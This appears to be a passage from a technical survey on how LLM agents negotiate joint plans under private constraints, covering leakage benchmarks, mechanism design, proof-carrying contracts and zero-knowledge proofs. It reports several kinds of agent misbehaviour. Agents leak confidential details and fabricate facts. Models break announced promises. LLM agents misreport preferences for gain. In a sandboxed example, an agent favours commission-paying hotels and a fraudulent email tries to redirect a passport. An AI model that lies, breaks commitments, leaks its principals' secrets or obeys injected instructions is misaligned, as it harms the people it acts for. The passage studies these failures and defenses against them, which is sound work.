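To measure leakage, Zou and colleagues asked each agent after every meeting how its beliefs about the other calendars had changed. They counted only changes towards the truth, and the largest possible change about one slot counted as one unit. After deducting five units for necessary communication, they found that each calendar leaked between 3.5 and 19.2 units per game. These figures are probably underestimates, since leakage was higher when estimated by a separate model that read the messages.

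The agents were better at hiding the reasons for their commitments than the commitments themselves. They leaked no personal details in these games. In an earlier set of 36,858 messages, 35 revealed a personal event such as a medical appointment, but 797 stated exact costs, which the instructions prohibited. Some agents passed on another agent's costs to a third agent.

Leaking less didn't always make coordination worse. When costs varied, Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest leakage and the lowest extra cost. GPT-5.4 Mini also leaked little but had the highest extra cost. It mentioned its own costs or constraints less often than the other models (6.3% against 29.2%), so its partners had less information to plan with.

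CalBench also tests whether the plan is safe. Its software works like a shield and rejects any attempt to move a fixed commitment, so every successful booking respects the fixed commitments of everyone involved. Some bookings failed because an agent tried to make such a move, and others because agents entered the same meeting in different slots. In a calendar, the second mistake only leaves a meeting unbooked. But if A's agent believes the plants agreed on (4, 2) while B's agent believes they agreed on (2, 3), the plants will draw (4, 3) and overload both the transformer and the cable, even though both plans are safe.

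Zou and colleagues also ran conventional protocols that don't use language models. The table shows the results when costs varied.

| Method | What agents tell the organiser | Meetings booked | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven language models | Whatever they choose | 77–84% | 0.24–1.49 |
| IMAP | The cost of every slot | 100% | 0.32 |
| DSM, cooperative setting | Scores for up to 12 slots at a time | 99% | 0.46 |
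| DSM, private setting | Scores for up to 2 slots at a time | 49% | 2.08 |
| SD-MAP | Yes or no to one slot at a time | 63% | 3.64 |

The protocols that widely shared costs or scores booked almost every meeting, while the two that revealed the least booked fewer than any language model. Zou and colleagues measured leakage on a different scale for the protocols than for the models, so their results don't show whether the models balance privacy and booking better than the protocols do.

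### Secrets that matter to the deal

In *MAGPIE* (October 2025), Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues tested 200 negotiations among three to seven agents whose private information affects what they can accept. In one, the agents discuss connecting at least 400 megawatts of renewable energy to a power grid. The head of a power company knows that one of its hubs is overloaded and needs a $200 million repair, and therefore pushes for a slow timetable and public money.

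The agents either received explicit instructions about what to keep private or had to work it out from the context. GPT-5 then judged whether each conversation revealed any of the private information.

| Model | Leaked without privacy instructions | Leaked with privacy instructions | Negotiations ending in agreement, without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 0% |
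| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 13.5% |

The paper's abstract says that GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of the private information despite explicit instructions not to, but the detailed results give that figure for agents without those instructions. Most leaks were hints, and GPT-5 fully revealed only 5.0% of the information when it had the instructions. But a hint can expose a constraint, just as one acceptance and one refusal can reveal B's exact limit.

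MAGPIE only partly tests whether the plan is safe. Its task score is the share of requirements, including the agents' own constraints, that the latest proposal meets, even if the agents haven't accepted that proposal. Suppose the two plants had three requirements: a value of at least 14 and the two private limits. The joint action (6, 1) would score two out of three even though it overloads A's transformer. Scores tended to be higher when agents leaked more private information.

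*PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, April 2026) measures how often agents complete a task while keeping their secrets. Two agents produce something together, such as a schedule or a document, under explicit rules about what each must not disclose. The table shows the results for pairs of agents running the same model over 100 scenarios.

| Model | Completed the task | Kept its secrets | Both |
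|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76% | 73% | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | 42% | 68% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 71% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19% | 66% | 6% |

The Qwen agents often seem to have succeeded by giving secrets away. These figures imply that they broke the privacy rules in 27 of their 42 successful runs, but in only 5 of the 58 failures. For GPT-5.1, leaks were about equally common in successful and failed runs.

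Secrecy also caused a more dangerous mistake. Agents that couldn't disclose a fact sometimes made one up. These fabrications accounted for 41% of the task failures that Park and colleagues sampled. If B's agent made up a higher limit for the cable, the plants could agree on a plan that overloads it, just as they could if B entered a false limit into a secure protocol.

Explicit privacy instructions helped, as they did in MAGPIE. Without them, the share of runs with no leak fell by 14.3 percentage points. Asking the agents to reason step by step about privacy did not consistently help.

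The "privacy constraints" in PAC-Bench limit what agents may say but don't restrict what they may agree to. The benchmark checks the result against the shared task's requirements, so it would detect a violation of an agent's private limit only if those requirements included it.

### Models from late 2026

Newer models still leak sensitive information. Guo, Chen and colleagues (*AgentCIScope*, October 2026) gave single agents 936 office tasks that involved such information. In one, a GPT-6 Astra agent updating a hiring manager about a candidate included a confidential background check. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% or 43.6% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra in 36.9% or 45.0%, depending on the software that ran them. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in 94.4%. When each agent attempted every task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points.

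These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to tempt agents into sharing too much and kept only those on which another agent had already leaked. The tasks don't involve a joint plan, so they don't test whether these models would agree on a safe one.

The agents were much better at protecting obviously sensitive information. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit-card details but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A cable's capacity looks more like a booking detail than a credit-card number, so an agent may not treat it as secret unless told to.

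### Plans that break a limit

Some benchmarks test directly whether the agreed plan satisfies everyone. In one task from *MASBench* (2026), agents with private schedules look for a common 20-minute slot. A proposal counts only if it fits every schedule completely, so the task in effect checks whether the proposal is in the jointly safe set.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 buyer-seller negotiations using nine models. In their July results, the weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest. They therefore recommend that software check the profit before a weaker model accepts a deal. They measured whether deals avoided a loss for each side, but not how much the agents revealed.

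*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured how often agents revealed a private limit and how often they broke it. The agents negotiated refunds, bills and sales on behalf of a person with a private limit, against a scripted opponent that never went beyond its own limit. Across 17 models with publicly available weights, agents agreed to something worse than the person's limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations and revealed the limit in 2% to 80%. Sixteen of the 17 models revealed the limit more often than they broke it.

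In some negotiations, the person tightened the limit partway through. Of the agreements reached after such a change, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. The two plants would face the same risk if hot weather reduced the cable's capacity during a negotiation.

### Letting software do the negotiating

The plants could use language models only to translate each manager's description of the limits into a formula. Ordinary software would then run one of the searches or secure computations described earlier. The agents could not reveal extra facts, and the software would check every joint action against the formulas.

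Two of Liu's results suggest that rule-based software would help agents respect their constraints. A simple rule-based agent achieved the right outcome without breaching its duties in 92% of Liu's test scenarios, compared with 75% for the best language model, although Liu wrote its rules knowing how the scenarios were built. Liu also gave one model a software guard that checked binding decisions. The guard prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it didn't inspect messages, so it didn't stop the model from revealing secrets.

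In *MNC*, published in August 2026, Xu, Fan and colleagues restricted the messages themselves. An application's developer specifies the possible messages, from a full explanation to a bare "this slot works". Software rules out any that don't give the recipient enough information to do its job, then sends the least revealing of the rest.

Xu and colleagues compared restricted messages with unrestricted sharing on MAGPIE scenarios, using three small, older models. Restricting messages raised the proportion of completed tasks from 37.3% to 56.7% and of satisfied constraints from 83.2% to 91.0%. It also reduced how much the internal messages helped an attacker guess private facts, beyond what the public result revealed, from 32.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Even with the restriction, about one constraint in eleven remained unsatisfied.

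The method did less well when the recipient needed evidence derived from private facts. In a separate test of such cases, unrestricted sharing completed 86.5% of tasks but exposed forbidden information in 58.4%. Restricting messages cut exposure to 4.2% but completed only 68.4% of tasks. Passing difficult cases to a trusted broker raised completion to 80.4% and cut exposure to 1.6%, but the parties would again need to find a mediator they trust.

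A formal protocol can also leak private information through an agent's behaviour. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) points out that an opponent can infer a private budget from an agent's offers, concessions and response times, even when cryptography protects the underlying data. It proposes randomising the agent's behaviour to achieve differential privacy.

Translating written constraints into symbolic ones can also introduce errors. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) uses a language model to turn written knowledge into symbolic constraints for another system. If B's model did the same but attached "counts double" to the wrong plant, it would write 2x_A + x_B ≤ 8 instead of x_A + 2x_B ≤ 8. Even a flawless protocol would then return (0, 6), worth 18, which puts 12 units on a cable that carries 8.

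None of the negotiation experiments above measures how often models make such mistakes. B could catch this one before negotiating by having its manager check a few joint actions that the formula allows, including (0, 6). The check would stay within plant B, so A would learn nothing from it.

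## What happens if an agent misstates its constraint or breaks the agreement?

Neither secure computation nor a trusted mediator can stop a selfish plant from misreporting its limit or ignoring the joint action it agreed to.

### Two kinds of false limit

An agent overstates its constraint if it reports a stricter limit than the real one. Suppose A reports x_A + 2x_B ≤ 6 instead of x_A + x_B ≤ 6, as if B's draw loaded the transformer twice as much as A's. The best joint action under the reported limits is (6, 0), so A gains two units and B gets zero. Nothing overloads, because every joint action that satisfies the false limit also satisfies the real one. However, the total value falls from 14 to 12.

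B can do the same by claiming that A's draw loads the cable as much as its own, so that 2x_A + 2x_B ≤ 8. If A is honest, the outcome is (0, 4). Each plant gets more power by lying, whether or not the other does. If both lie, the outcome is (2, 2), which is worth only 10.

An agent understates its constraint if it claims a looser limit than it has, or none at all. If B conceals its limit, the outcome is (0, 6), which overloads B's cable. Understating a constraint can therefore make the outcome unsafe, not just less efficient as overstating does.

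Unlike an overload, an overstated limit leaves no evidence, because A's false report looks exactly like an honest report from a plant with a worse transformer. The motives also differ, because B has little reason to burn out its own cable unless the extra power is worth more than the repair or somebody else bears the damage, such as a hospital that depends on the same cable.

Zhang and Huang (2019), in *Efficient Network Sharing with Asymmetric Constraint Information*, show that overstating a constraint can also raise prices. A provider sells network capacity at a price equal to what the user would pay for the last unit. Suppose this price is 10 − x when the user buys x units, and each unit costs the provider 2. With ample capacity, the user buys 8 units at a price of 2 and the provider makes no profit. If the provider claims that it can supply only 4 units, the price rises to 6 and its profit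 to 16, while the total benefit to both falls from 32 to 24. The provider can achieve a similar effect by exaggerating how much data is lost in transit. In primal-dual learning, plant A could do this without misstating its limit, by sending B a higher multiplier than the true one.

### Paying for honest reports

The best-known remedy is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each agent for the loss that its report causes the others. Zhong and Angeli (2025), in *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks*, describe it for agents that want to keep their costs low. Each agent j reports a cost function v_j, and the mechanism picks the outcome o* with the lowest total reported cost. Agent i then pays

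p_i = Σ_{j≠i} v_j(o*) − min_x Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x)

The first term is the others' cost at the chosen outcome. The second is the lowest their cost could have been without agent i's input, so agent i can't influence it. Adding agent i's own cost to the first term gives the total cost, which the mechanism minimises if agent i tells the truth, so agent i can't do better by lying.

Suppose a unit of power is worth 2 to plant A and 3 to plant B, as in the public goal, and breaking its own limit is infinitely costly to a plant. If both are honest, they draw (4, 2), and B's power is worth 6. If A had no say, B would have drawn 4 units, worth 12, so A pays the difference of 6. By the same reasoning, B pays 4. The table shows what each plant gains, excluding any damage from an overload.

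| Reports | Draws | Gains of A and B without payments | Gains of A and B after VCG payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | (4, 2) | 8 and 6 | 2 and 2 |
| Only A overstates | (6, 0) | 12 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Only B overstates | (0, 4) | 0 and 12 | 0 and 0 |
| Both overstate | (2, 2) | 4 and 6 | −2 and −2 |
| B conceals its limit | (0, 6) | 0 and 18 | 0 and 6 |

The payments remove the reason to overstate, but B still has a reason to conceal a limit, because it gains 6 by concealing it and only 2 by being honest. Concealment leaves B worse off only if B bears more than 4 in damage from the overload. If the hospital bears the damage instead, VCG rewards B for the dangerous lie.

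The payments also leave both honest plants worse off than if they had lied to each other without any payments, because the plants produce 14 and hand over 10. Returning the money in a way that depends on the reports could make lying profitable again. Zhang and Huang note that no one-shot mechanism in which honesty is always the best strategy can guarantee the best outcome, a balanced budget and willing participants all at once.

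The bills also reveal private information. A knows that B's power is worth 6 at (4, 2), so A can infer from a bill of 6 that B could have earned 12 without A. A can then conclude that B's cable allows (0, 4), which A couldn't have learned from the joint action alone.

### When the constraints are private too

When agents' values are private but their constraints are public, a lie can lead to a poor choice but not an infeasible one, because the mechanism considers only options that everyone knows to be feasible. This protection is lost when constraints are private, and much of the literature assumes they are not. *Existence and Computation of Fair Allocations under Constraints* (2026) treats constraints as public when it studies truthful reports, and explains that this avoids infeasible allocations. Zhong and Angeli let agents keep their cost functions from the central authority, but require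 a commonly known set of permitted decisions. They also warn that an agent that follows the algorithm with a false cost function is very hard to detect.

According to *DLMP-based Coordination Procedure for Decentralized Demand Response under Distribution Network Constraints* (2020), a standard VCG mechanism requires each agent to give the operator all its constraints and costs. A decentralised version still has to solve one additional problem per agent to calculate the payments, and the paper considers both versions impractical.

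Budget limits cause a further problem, because the payments themselves can exceed them. In *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions*, Bhattacharya, Conitzer and colleagues (2009) study bidders with private budgets, for whom VCG no longer works. Earlier research had shown that no deterministic auction of a standard kind can both make honesty optimal and complete every mutually beneficial trade. Bhattacharya and colleagues find a way around this for an infinitely divisible good. They prove that in one existing auction, a bidder never gains by understating its budget, so the auctioneer only has to deter bidders from overstating theirs.

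An auctioneer can deter bidders from overstating their budgets by asking for proof of funds or by randomising the charge. Suppose a bidder claims a budget of 10 and owes 4. The auctioneer charges it 10 with a probability of 40% and nothing otherwise, which still averages 4. A bidder whose real budget is 5 now risks a bill it can't pay. For the two plants, the equivalent of proof of funds would be an inspection report on B's cable, which would reveal B's limit. The equivalent of the random charge would be occasionally running the cable at its claimed capacity, which deters a false claim only by risking an overload.

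The result also depends on the good being divisible. In one example, bidders with budgets of 6, 5 and 4 compete for four indivisible units, and each bidder values a unit at 3. The bidder with the smallest budget gains nothing by being honest, but it can again profit by overstating its constraint. If it claims a budget of 3, it gets a unit for about 2.83.

Zhang and Huang designed what they describe as the first mechanisms for networks in which both the agents' benefits and the constraints are private. Their first mechanism splits each shared constraint into individual ones and lets the agents choose their own actions, so they don't have to reveal their private information. It reaches the best outcome with a balanced budget if someone can monitor how much each agent's action affects the shared resource. If nobody can, their second mechanism still reaches the best outcome but does not balance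 the budget. Both guarantees hold at an equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. This is weaker than VCG's guarantee, under which honesty is best for each agent whatever the others do.

Even when honesty is the best strategy, an agent may not find it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* ran 30 VCG auctions with each of two language models. One bid its exact valuation every time, while the other usually came close but bid exactly in only 3.3% of trials. Agents can also learn to exploit rules that reward lying. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that misreported their preferences under the Boston mechanism, a matching rule, got better partners at the expense of others. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines a payment related to VCG with occasional checks of the outcome. These checks help only if the outcome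 exposes the lie, and an overstated limit never shows up as an overload.

### Agreeing and then deviating

If A agrees to draw 4 but draws 6, B can detect the breach from the load on its own cable and demand compensation. This may be enough for a constraint on the average, but it comes too late for a constraint on the peak. An assume-guarantee contract doesn't prevent the breach either.

Language models often break promises when they gain from doing so. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six games in which agents announce an action publicly and then choose one privately. In one game, each agent announces how many fish it will take from a lake that collapses if the total catch exceeds a threshold. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. In games with only two possible actions, they took more than 70% of the opportunities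 to gain by deviating. In most cases, their written reasoning showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise.

The experimenters chose the announcements, so the models might take promises they chose themselves more seriously. The games also had no penalty for breaking a promise. Still, the results give little reason to rely on an announcement alone.

### A proof with every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposes preventing breaches instead of punishing them. Its system lets an agent act only if it supplies a proof that the action complies with the contract. In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which may favour hotels that pay the agency a commission.

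First, the parties write a formal contract with clauses that must hold at all times: total commitments stay within €2,000 including fees, the passport goes only to the designated consulate, and every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The contract also states the goal of a room for each night and a granted visa. Since no formula can determine whether a hotel is suitable, the parties choose a model and a prompt in advance and accept the model's ratings as final.

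Next, both parties check the Airlock, the paper's name for the program that will enforce the contract. The processor signs evidence of which program is running inside a protected area, and each party compares this with the published code. This check, called attestation, means that neither party has to trust the company that hosts the Airlock. The Airlock holds the passport and a €300 fee for the agency, and runs the agency's agent in a sandbox. The agent can affect the outside world only through the tools listed in the contract.

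The agent then works as usual, but attaches a proof to every tool call. The proofs are in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check. The Airlock itself writes the statement to be proved, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. Let s be the state of the contract's records, v the part of it that the agent sees, and C(s) the statement that all clauses hold. The tool's model D(i, s, s′) says that a call with input i, starting from s, may pass through s′. The agent must prove that, for every s that matches v and satisfies C,

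D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and C(s′) holds for every s′ for which D(i, s, s′) holds

The first part rules out calls the model doesn't cover, for which the second part would be trivially true. The second part covers every result the model allows, including moments when the call is only half finished. The situation may change while the agent prepares its proof, so the full version also covers changes during a limited number of the Airlock's own control steps.

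If the agent has committed €900 of the €2,000 budget for the first night and wants to commit up to €500 for the second, it proves that 900 + 500 ≤ 2,000. A fixed limit of €600 per night would also keep spending within the budget, but it would have blocked the €900 room even if the other two nights cost €500 each.

Finally, the Airlock checks the proof and either carries out the call or returns an error. In the paper's sample session, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists. The agent requests a rating and gets 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded answer. Later, an email instructs the agent to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the bribe or the fraudulent email, because neither can make a false statement provable.

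Once the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa has been granted, the Airlock releases the €300 without asking the family again. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock ends the contract and refunds the money.

### What the theorem assumes

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that safety holds at every instant from the contract's start until it closes, whatever the agent requests or intends. For the two plants, this would guarantee that a peak constraint is met. The theorem has seven assumptions, and each could fail in the travel contract.

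| Assumption | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | The agent books an unrated hotel |
| The tools' models include everything the tools can do | An unexpected fee takes spending above €2,000 |
| The control routine starts the contract safely and keeps it safe between calls | The deadline passes without a refund |
| The Airlock runs exactly as specified | The agent changes the hotel after the check |
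| The records describe the world correctly | The ledger misses payments that have no receipt yet |
| Keeping the clauses is enough for safety | The clauses cap each booking but not the total |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent emails the passport itself |

Several of these assumptions concern outside companies, but none concerns the agent's honesty. The Airlock records the maximum charge before it sends a payment instruction, which keeps its ledger correct, but the payment provider must still refuse to charge more than that maximum. Attestation can't help with this because it verifies only which program is running, not whether the provider honors its commitments or a hotel's confirmation is true.

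A contract can also satisfy the theorem and still be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. Likewise, if a contract included A's false limit of x_A + 2x_B ≤ 6, the Airlock would enforce it as strictly as a true one.

The guarantee covers safety but not whether agents complete their task. An agent that can't find proofs in time does no harm, but it doesn't book the trip either. The paper includes computer-checked versions of its theorems but no experiments on how often agents find the proofs they need or how often people write the contract they meant.

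### Private clauses and several agents

Both parties can read the log of accepted requests. They also read the contract before signing it, so if the two plants wrote their limits into a contract, each would learn the other's.

The contract can hide part of the state from the agent, as it hides the contents of the passport. B could therefore store its limit d as a hidden record and show A only the clause x_A + 2x_B ≤ d. But A's agent would then have to prove its action safe for every value of d it can't rule out. If A also hid its limit, and everyone knew only that the limits were at least 4 and 6, the best joint action the agents could prove safe would be (2, 2), as under differential privacy with δ = 0.

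B could instead put its limit inside a program that answers yes or no to each proposal. The plants could then reach (4, 2), but A could use its twelve questions to work out B's limit. A also couldn't inspect the secret part of the program, so it couldn't tell whether the limit inside was B's real one.

The paper covers one agent under one contract and leaves the case of several agents sharing resources to a second paper. If A had its own contract, B's draw would count as an outside change, and A's proofs would have to hold for every draw B might choose. If B could draw up to 6, A could prove its transformer safe only by drawing nothing.

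A single contract for both plants could let them change their draws in one call, since the paper allows a tool to run two operations together. The proof would then have to cover the transition as well as the result. For example, to move from (4, 2) to (0, 4), A would have to reduce its draw before B increased its own, so that the plants never pass through (4, 4).

The existing system could already handle the fixed division described earlier. The plants would use a secure computation to find the caps of 4 and 2, and each would then sign a contract that contains only its own cap. Neither contract would need to state a private limit, and neither agent's proofs would depend on what the other was doing. The caps would still depend on the plants reporting their limits accurately. Each plant would also need to draw all its power through a circuit breaker that only the Airlock controls. If A could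 run a second line around the breaker, it could draw 6 while every proof remained valid.

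## What can be proved about a secret system or against a secret rule?

Both parties to a proof-carrying contract can read its clauses, but one may not want to reveal that much. Plant A may want to prove, without disclosing its control software, that the software never draws more than 4 units. Plant B may want to check A's draws against a limit that A can't see. Cryptographic proofs can help with both tasks, and most of them begin with a commitment.

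### Commitments

A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, use a standard scheme in which a party commits to a number v by picking a random number r and publishing

Com(v; r) = g^v · h^r

The bases g and h are public. For example, suppose g is 2, h is 3 and the arithmetic is modulo 23. If B commits to its cable limit of 8 with r = 5, it publishes 2⁸ × 3⁵, which is 16. B can later open the commitment by revealing 8 and 5, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

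The commitment is hiding because the 16 fits other limits equally well. For example, a limit of 9 also gives 16 if r is 9. A commitment must also be binding, meaning B can't open it to a different number later. With numbers this small, B could find an alternative by trial and error. Real systems use numbers of around 255 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find an alternative at that size.

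Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the numbers inside them, so people can add committed numbers without seeing them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a secret is true and reveals nothing else about the secret. B could prove that it knows how to open the commitment 16 as follows:

1. B picks two random numbers, 4 and 7, and sends A the value 2⁴ × 3⁷, which is 9 modulo 23.
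2. A picks a random challenge from 0 to 10, in this case 2.
3. B multiplies its secrets, 8 and 5, by the challenge and adds the random numbers. Modulo 11, it gets 4 + 2×8 = 9 and 7 + 2×5 = 6, and sends both to A.
4. A checks that 2⁹ × 3⁶ equals 9 × 16². Both are 4 modulo 23.

*Formalization of security* (2026) lists the three main properties of such proofs. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. This holds here because the two sides in step 4 always match if B follows the steps.

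Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a tiny probability of convincing the verifier of something false. Anyone who can answer two different challenges after the same first message can calculate the secrets from the two answers. If B didn't know the secrets, it could therefore prepare for only one of the 11 challenges. Real systems have so many possible challenges that a guess will almost certainly fail.

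Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. The formal definition, as in *zk-Agreements* (2025), requires that a simulator without the secret could produce messages that look just like the real ones. In this example, the simulator could choose the challenge and the answers first and then calculate a first message that fits them. A could therefore have made up its entire record of the conversation.

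B can also replace A's challenge with a hash of the earlier messages, a scrambled digest whose value B can't control. B can then write the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later. More elaborate proofs of this kind show that committed numbers satisfy an equation, or that a committed number lies within a given range.

The right method depends on what has to stay secret. If only the rule is secret, its owner can check the public system alone. If only the system is secret, its owner can write a zero-knowledge proof that the system follows the rule. If both are secret, neither party knows enough to write the proof, so they have to compute together whether the system follows the rule.

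### A secret program and a public rule

Model checking proves that every possible run of a system follows a rule, while testing checks only some of them. Berrang and colleagues give a method for the system's owner to prove this to others without showing them the system. The owner publishes a certificate explaining why the rule holds, a commitment to the system, and a zero-knowledge proof that the certificate fits the committed system.

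The certificate is a ranking function V. It gives each state an upper bound on how many more bad steps can follow, or infinity if it sets no bound. The state also includes the memory of a small automaton that watches for violations. V must meet three conditions:

- V is finite in every starting state.
- V never rises when the system takes a step from a state where V is finite.
- V falls whenever such a step is a bad one.

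V is a whole number and can't fall below zero, so the system can take only finitely many bad steps.

In one example, a computer tries to open a connection and waits for a reply. It makes up to three attempts, with a random waiting time for each. The rule is that it must not wait forever, so every step spent waiting counts as bad. While it waits, the certificate uses

V = 513 − 256 × (attempts that have timed out) + (waiting time left)

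Each step of waiting lowers V by 1. A new attempt adds at most 255 to V for waiting time but subtracts 256, so V falls then too.

For a peak constraint, the certificate can be just a list of safe states that the system never leaves. If plant A's only state is its current draw, it can prove that it never draws more than 4 by using the list 0 to 4. Anyone can work out that A would contradict this list by starting at 5 or 6, or by making one of the ten moves from a draw on the list to 5 or 6. A has to prove that its secret program does none of these things.

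In the explicit version of the method, A turns its program into a polynomial that equals 1 for each move the program can make and 0 for each move it can't. A commits to the polynomial and proves that it is 0 for all ten forbidden moves. This is true exactly when the polynomial is divisible by another one that everybody can calculate, so A only has to prove divisibility. A second polynomial covers the starting states. Each proof is the same short length however many states there are. But somebody has to generate a secret number in advance and then destroy it, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs.

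The proof shows only what the committed program can't do. A program that makes no moves would pass, so someone still has to establish that the program A committed to is the one that runs the plant.

The symbolic version handles far more states, but the program must consist of linear inequalities over whole numbers, such as "if the draw is below 4, raise it by 1". A then has to prove that the inequalities describing its program and those describing a violation have no common solution. One way is to multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them to get a contradiction.

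The argument that no safe joint action is worth more than 14 has this form. Take the two private limits and suppose that some safe joint action is worth at least 15:

x_A + x_B ≤ 6

x_A + 2x_B ≤ 8

−2x_A − 3x_B ≤ −15

Adding the three lines gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible. A mediator that knew both limits could commit to them and prove in zero knowledge that it knows multipliers that produce such a contradiction. Everyone would then know, without seeing either limit, that (4, 2) is the best choice.

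A realistic program produces hundreds or thousands of such statements. Berrang and colleagues combine them into one by adding them up, weighted by different powers of a random number. This creates terms that mix data from different statements, which a cheating prover could use to cancel an error. They prevent this by using exponents such as 0, 1, 3 and 4, for which no mixed term has the same power as a genuine statement. Exponents of 0, 1 and 2 would fail, because 0 + 2 = 1 + 1.

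Within two hours, the explicit version could handle about 4,000 states (2¹²) and the symbolic version about two million (2²¹). The table shows how long preparing and writing the proof took for four systems.

| System | States | Explicit version | Symbolic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a connection | about 390 | 19 seconds | 1 minute |
| Requesting a network address, small | about 3,600 | 35 minutes | 26 minutes |
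| Requesting a network address, large | about 2 million | over 2 hours | 26 minutes |
| Scheduling five processes | about 1,200 | 34 minutes | ran out of memory |

The symbolic version's running time depends on the number of statements to prove, not the number of states, so it is the same for both address systems. The scheduler has few states but more than 38,000 statements to prove.

Berrang and colleagues warn that the published rule and certificate can reveal information about the secret system, however good the cryptography is. Suppose the public rule only requires A to draw at most 5. If A publishes the list 0 to 4 as its certificate, B learns that A never draws 5. A could publish 0 to 5 instead, provided its program never moves from 5 to 6. Finding certificates that reveal little is an open problem, according to Berrang and colleagues.

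A missing proof isn't evidence of a violation either, because a safe program may have no certificate of the required form.

### Secret neural networks

Many learned policies are neural networks, which are hard to express as a short list of linear inequalities. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system for proving facts about a network while keeping its weights secret. The paper uses it mainly to prove local robustness, meaning that no small change to a particular input changes the network's decision. The same method can prove that a network's output stays below a bound for every input in a given range. If A's policy were a network that outputs a draw, A could use PANDA to prove that the draw stays at or below 4 for every sensor reading in a given range.

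PANDA builds on an existing method called CROWN, which encloses the output of each neuron between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the network. A common type of neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input lies between −1 and 3, the output never rises above the line from (−1, 0) to (3, 3). To prove this for the whole interval, the prover only has to check the two ends. For neurons with an S-shaped response, it has to check four points.

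To save time, the prover searches outside the proof for good lines and then proves only that they are valid. Showing which of several cases applies to a neuron could reveal something about the weights, so PANDA checks conditions that have the same form in every case.

The largest networks in the tests had 2.9 million parameters. With the common type of neuron, a proof took just under four minutes to produce on one processor core and ten seconds to check. With S-shaped neurons, these times rose to about five and a half minutes and 14 seconds. CROWN alone needs about half a second, so secrecy multiplies the time by several hundred. An earlier system, FairProof, could handle only about 100 parameters.

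Each proof covers one range of inputs, and the bounds become looser as the range widens. In the example above, the upper line is 0.75 above the true output when the input is 0. If the range were ten times as wide, the gap would be 7.5. A proof can therefore fail for a wide range even though the network is safe. A could divide the range into smaller pieces and prove each one, but the computing time grows quickly. A proof for a small network that controls a simulated moon lander took 37 seconds, so 10,000 pieces would take more than four days on one core.

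The software that Zhong and colleagues timed isn't zero-knowledge, because it uses simpler versions of the protocols. They estimate that full secrecy would increase proving time by only a small constant factor. PANDA also discloses the number and size of the network's layers, and its proofs cover a version of the network with rounded numbers. Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of rounding but didn't prove a bound on it. According to them, a concurrent system called Azkaban guarantees that rounding can't invalidate a proof, but it is slower and produces larger proofs.

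### Checking a running system against a secret rule

Some rules work better if the system's owner doesn't know them. Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification*, give the example of English hospitals whose funding depended on performance targets. Many reorganised to meet the targets, and at the Mid Staffordshire trust the pursuit of financial targets led to patient neglect. A hospital that doesn't know which figures count can't tailor its work to them. Plant B has a simpler reason to hide its rule, which is that the rule contains the plant's limit.

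Henzinger and colleagues' protocols check a system while it runs. The rule is a small state machine with a memory, such as a counter. In each round, the system's latest output updates the memory, and the machine produces one bit showing whether the system has broken the rule. The monitor learns this bit but not the output or the updated memory.

If both sides know the rule, they can use Yao's garbled circuits. In each round, the system encrypts the rule's circuit again and the monitor evaluates it. The random codes for the memory at the end of one round are also the input codes for the next, so the memory carries over without either side reading it.

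If the rule is secret, the system can't encrypt the circuit by itself because it doesn't know how the gates are connected. Henzinger and colleagues solve this in four steps:

1. The monitor builds the circuit from identical gates. It gives each gate's output a random label g, and gives any input that this output feeds the label g^t, where t is a secret number.
2. The system picks two secret powers, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1. It raises every label to both powers and uses the results as codes.
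3. The monitor opens a gate and finds a code g^α, where α is one of the two powers.
4. The monitor raises this code to the power t to get the code for the next gate's input, because (g^α)^t = (g^t)^α.

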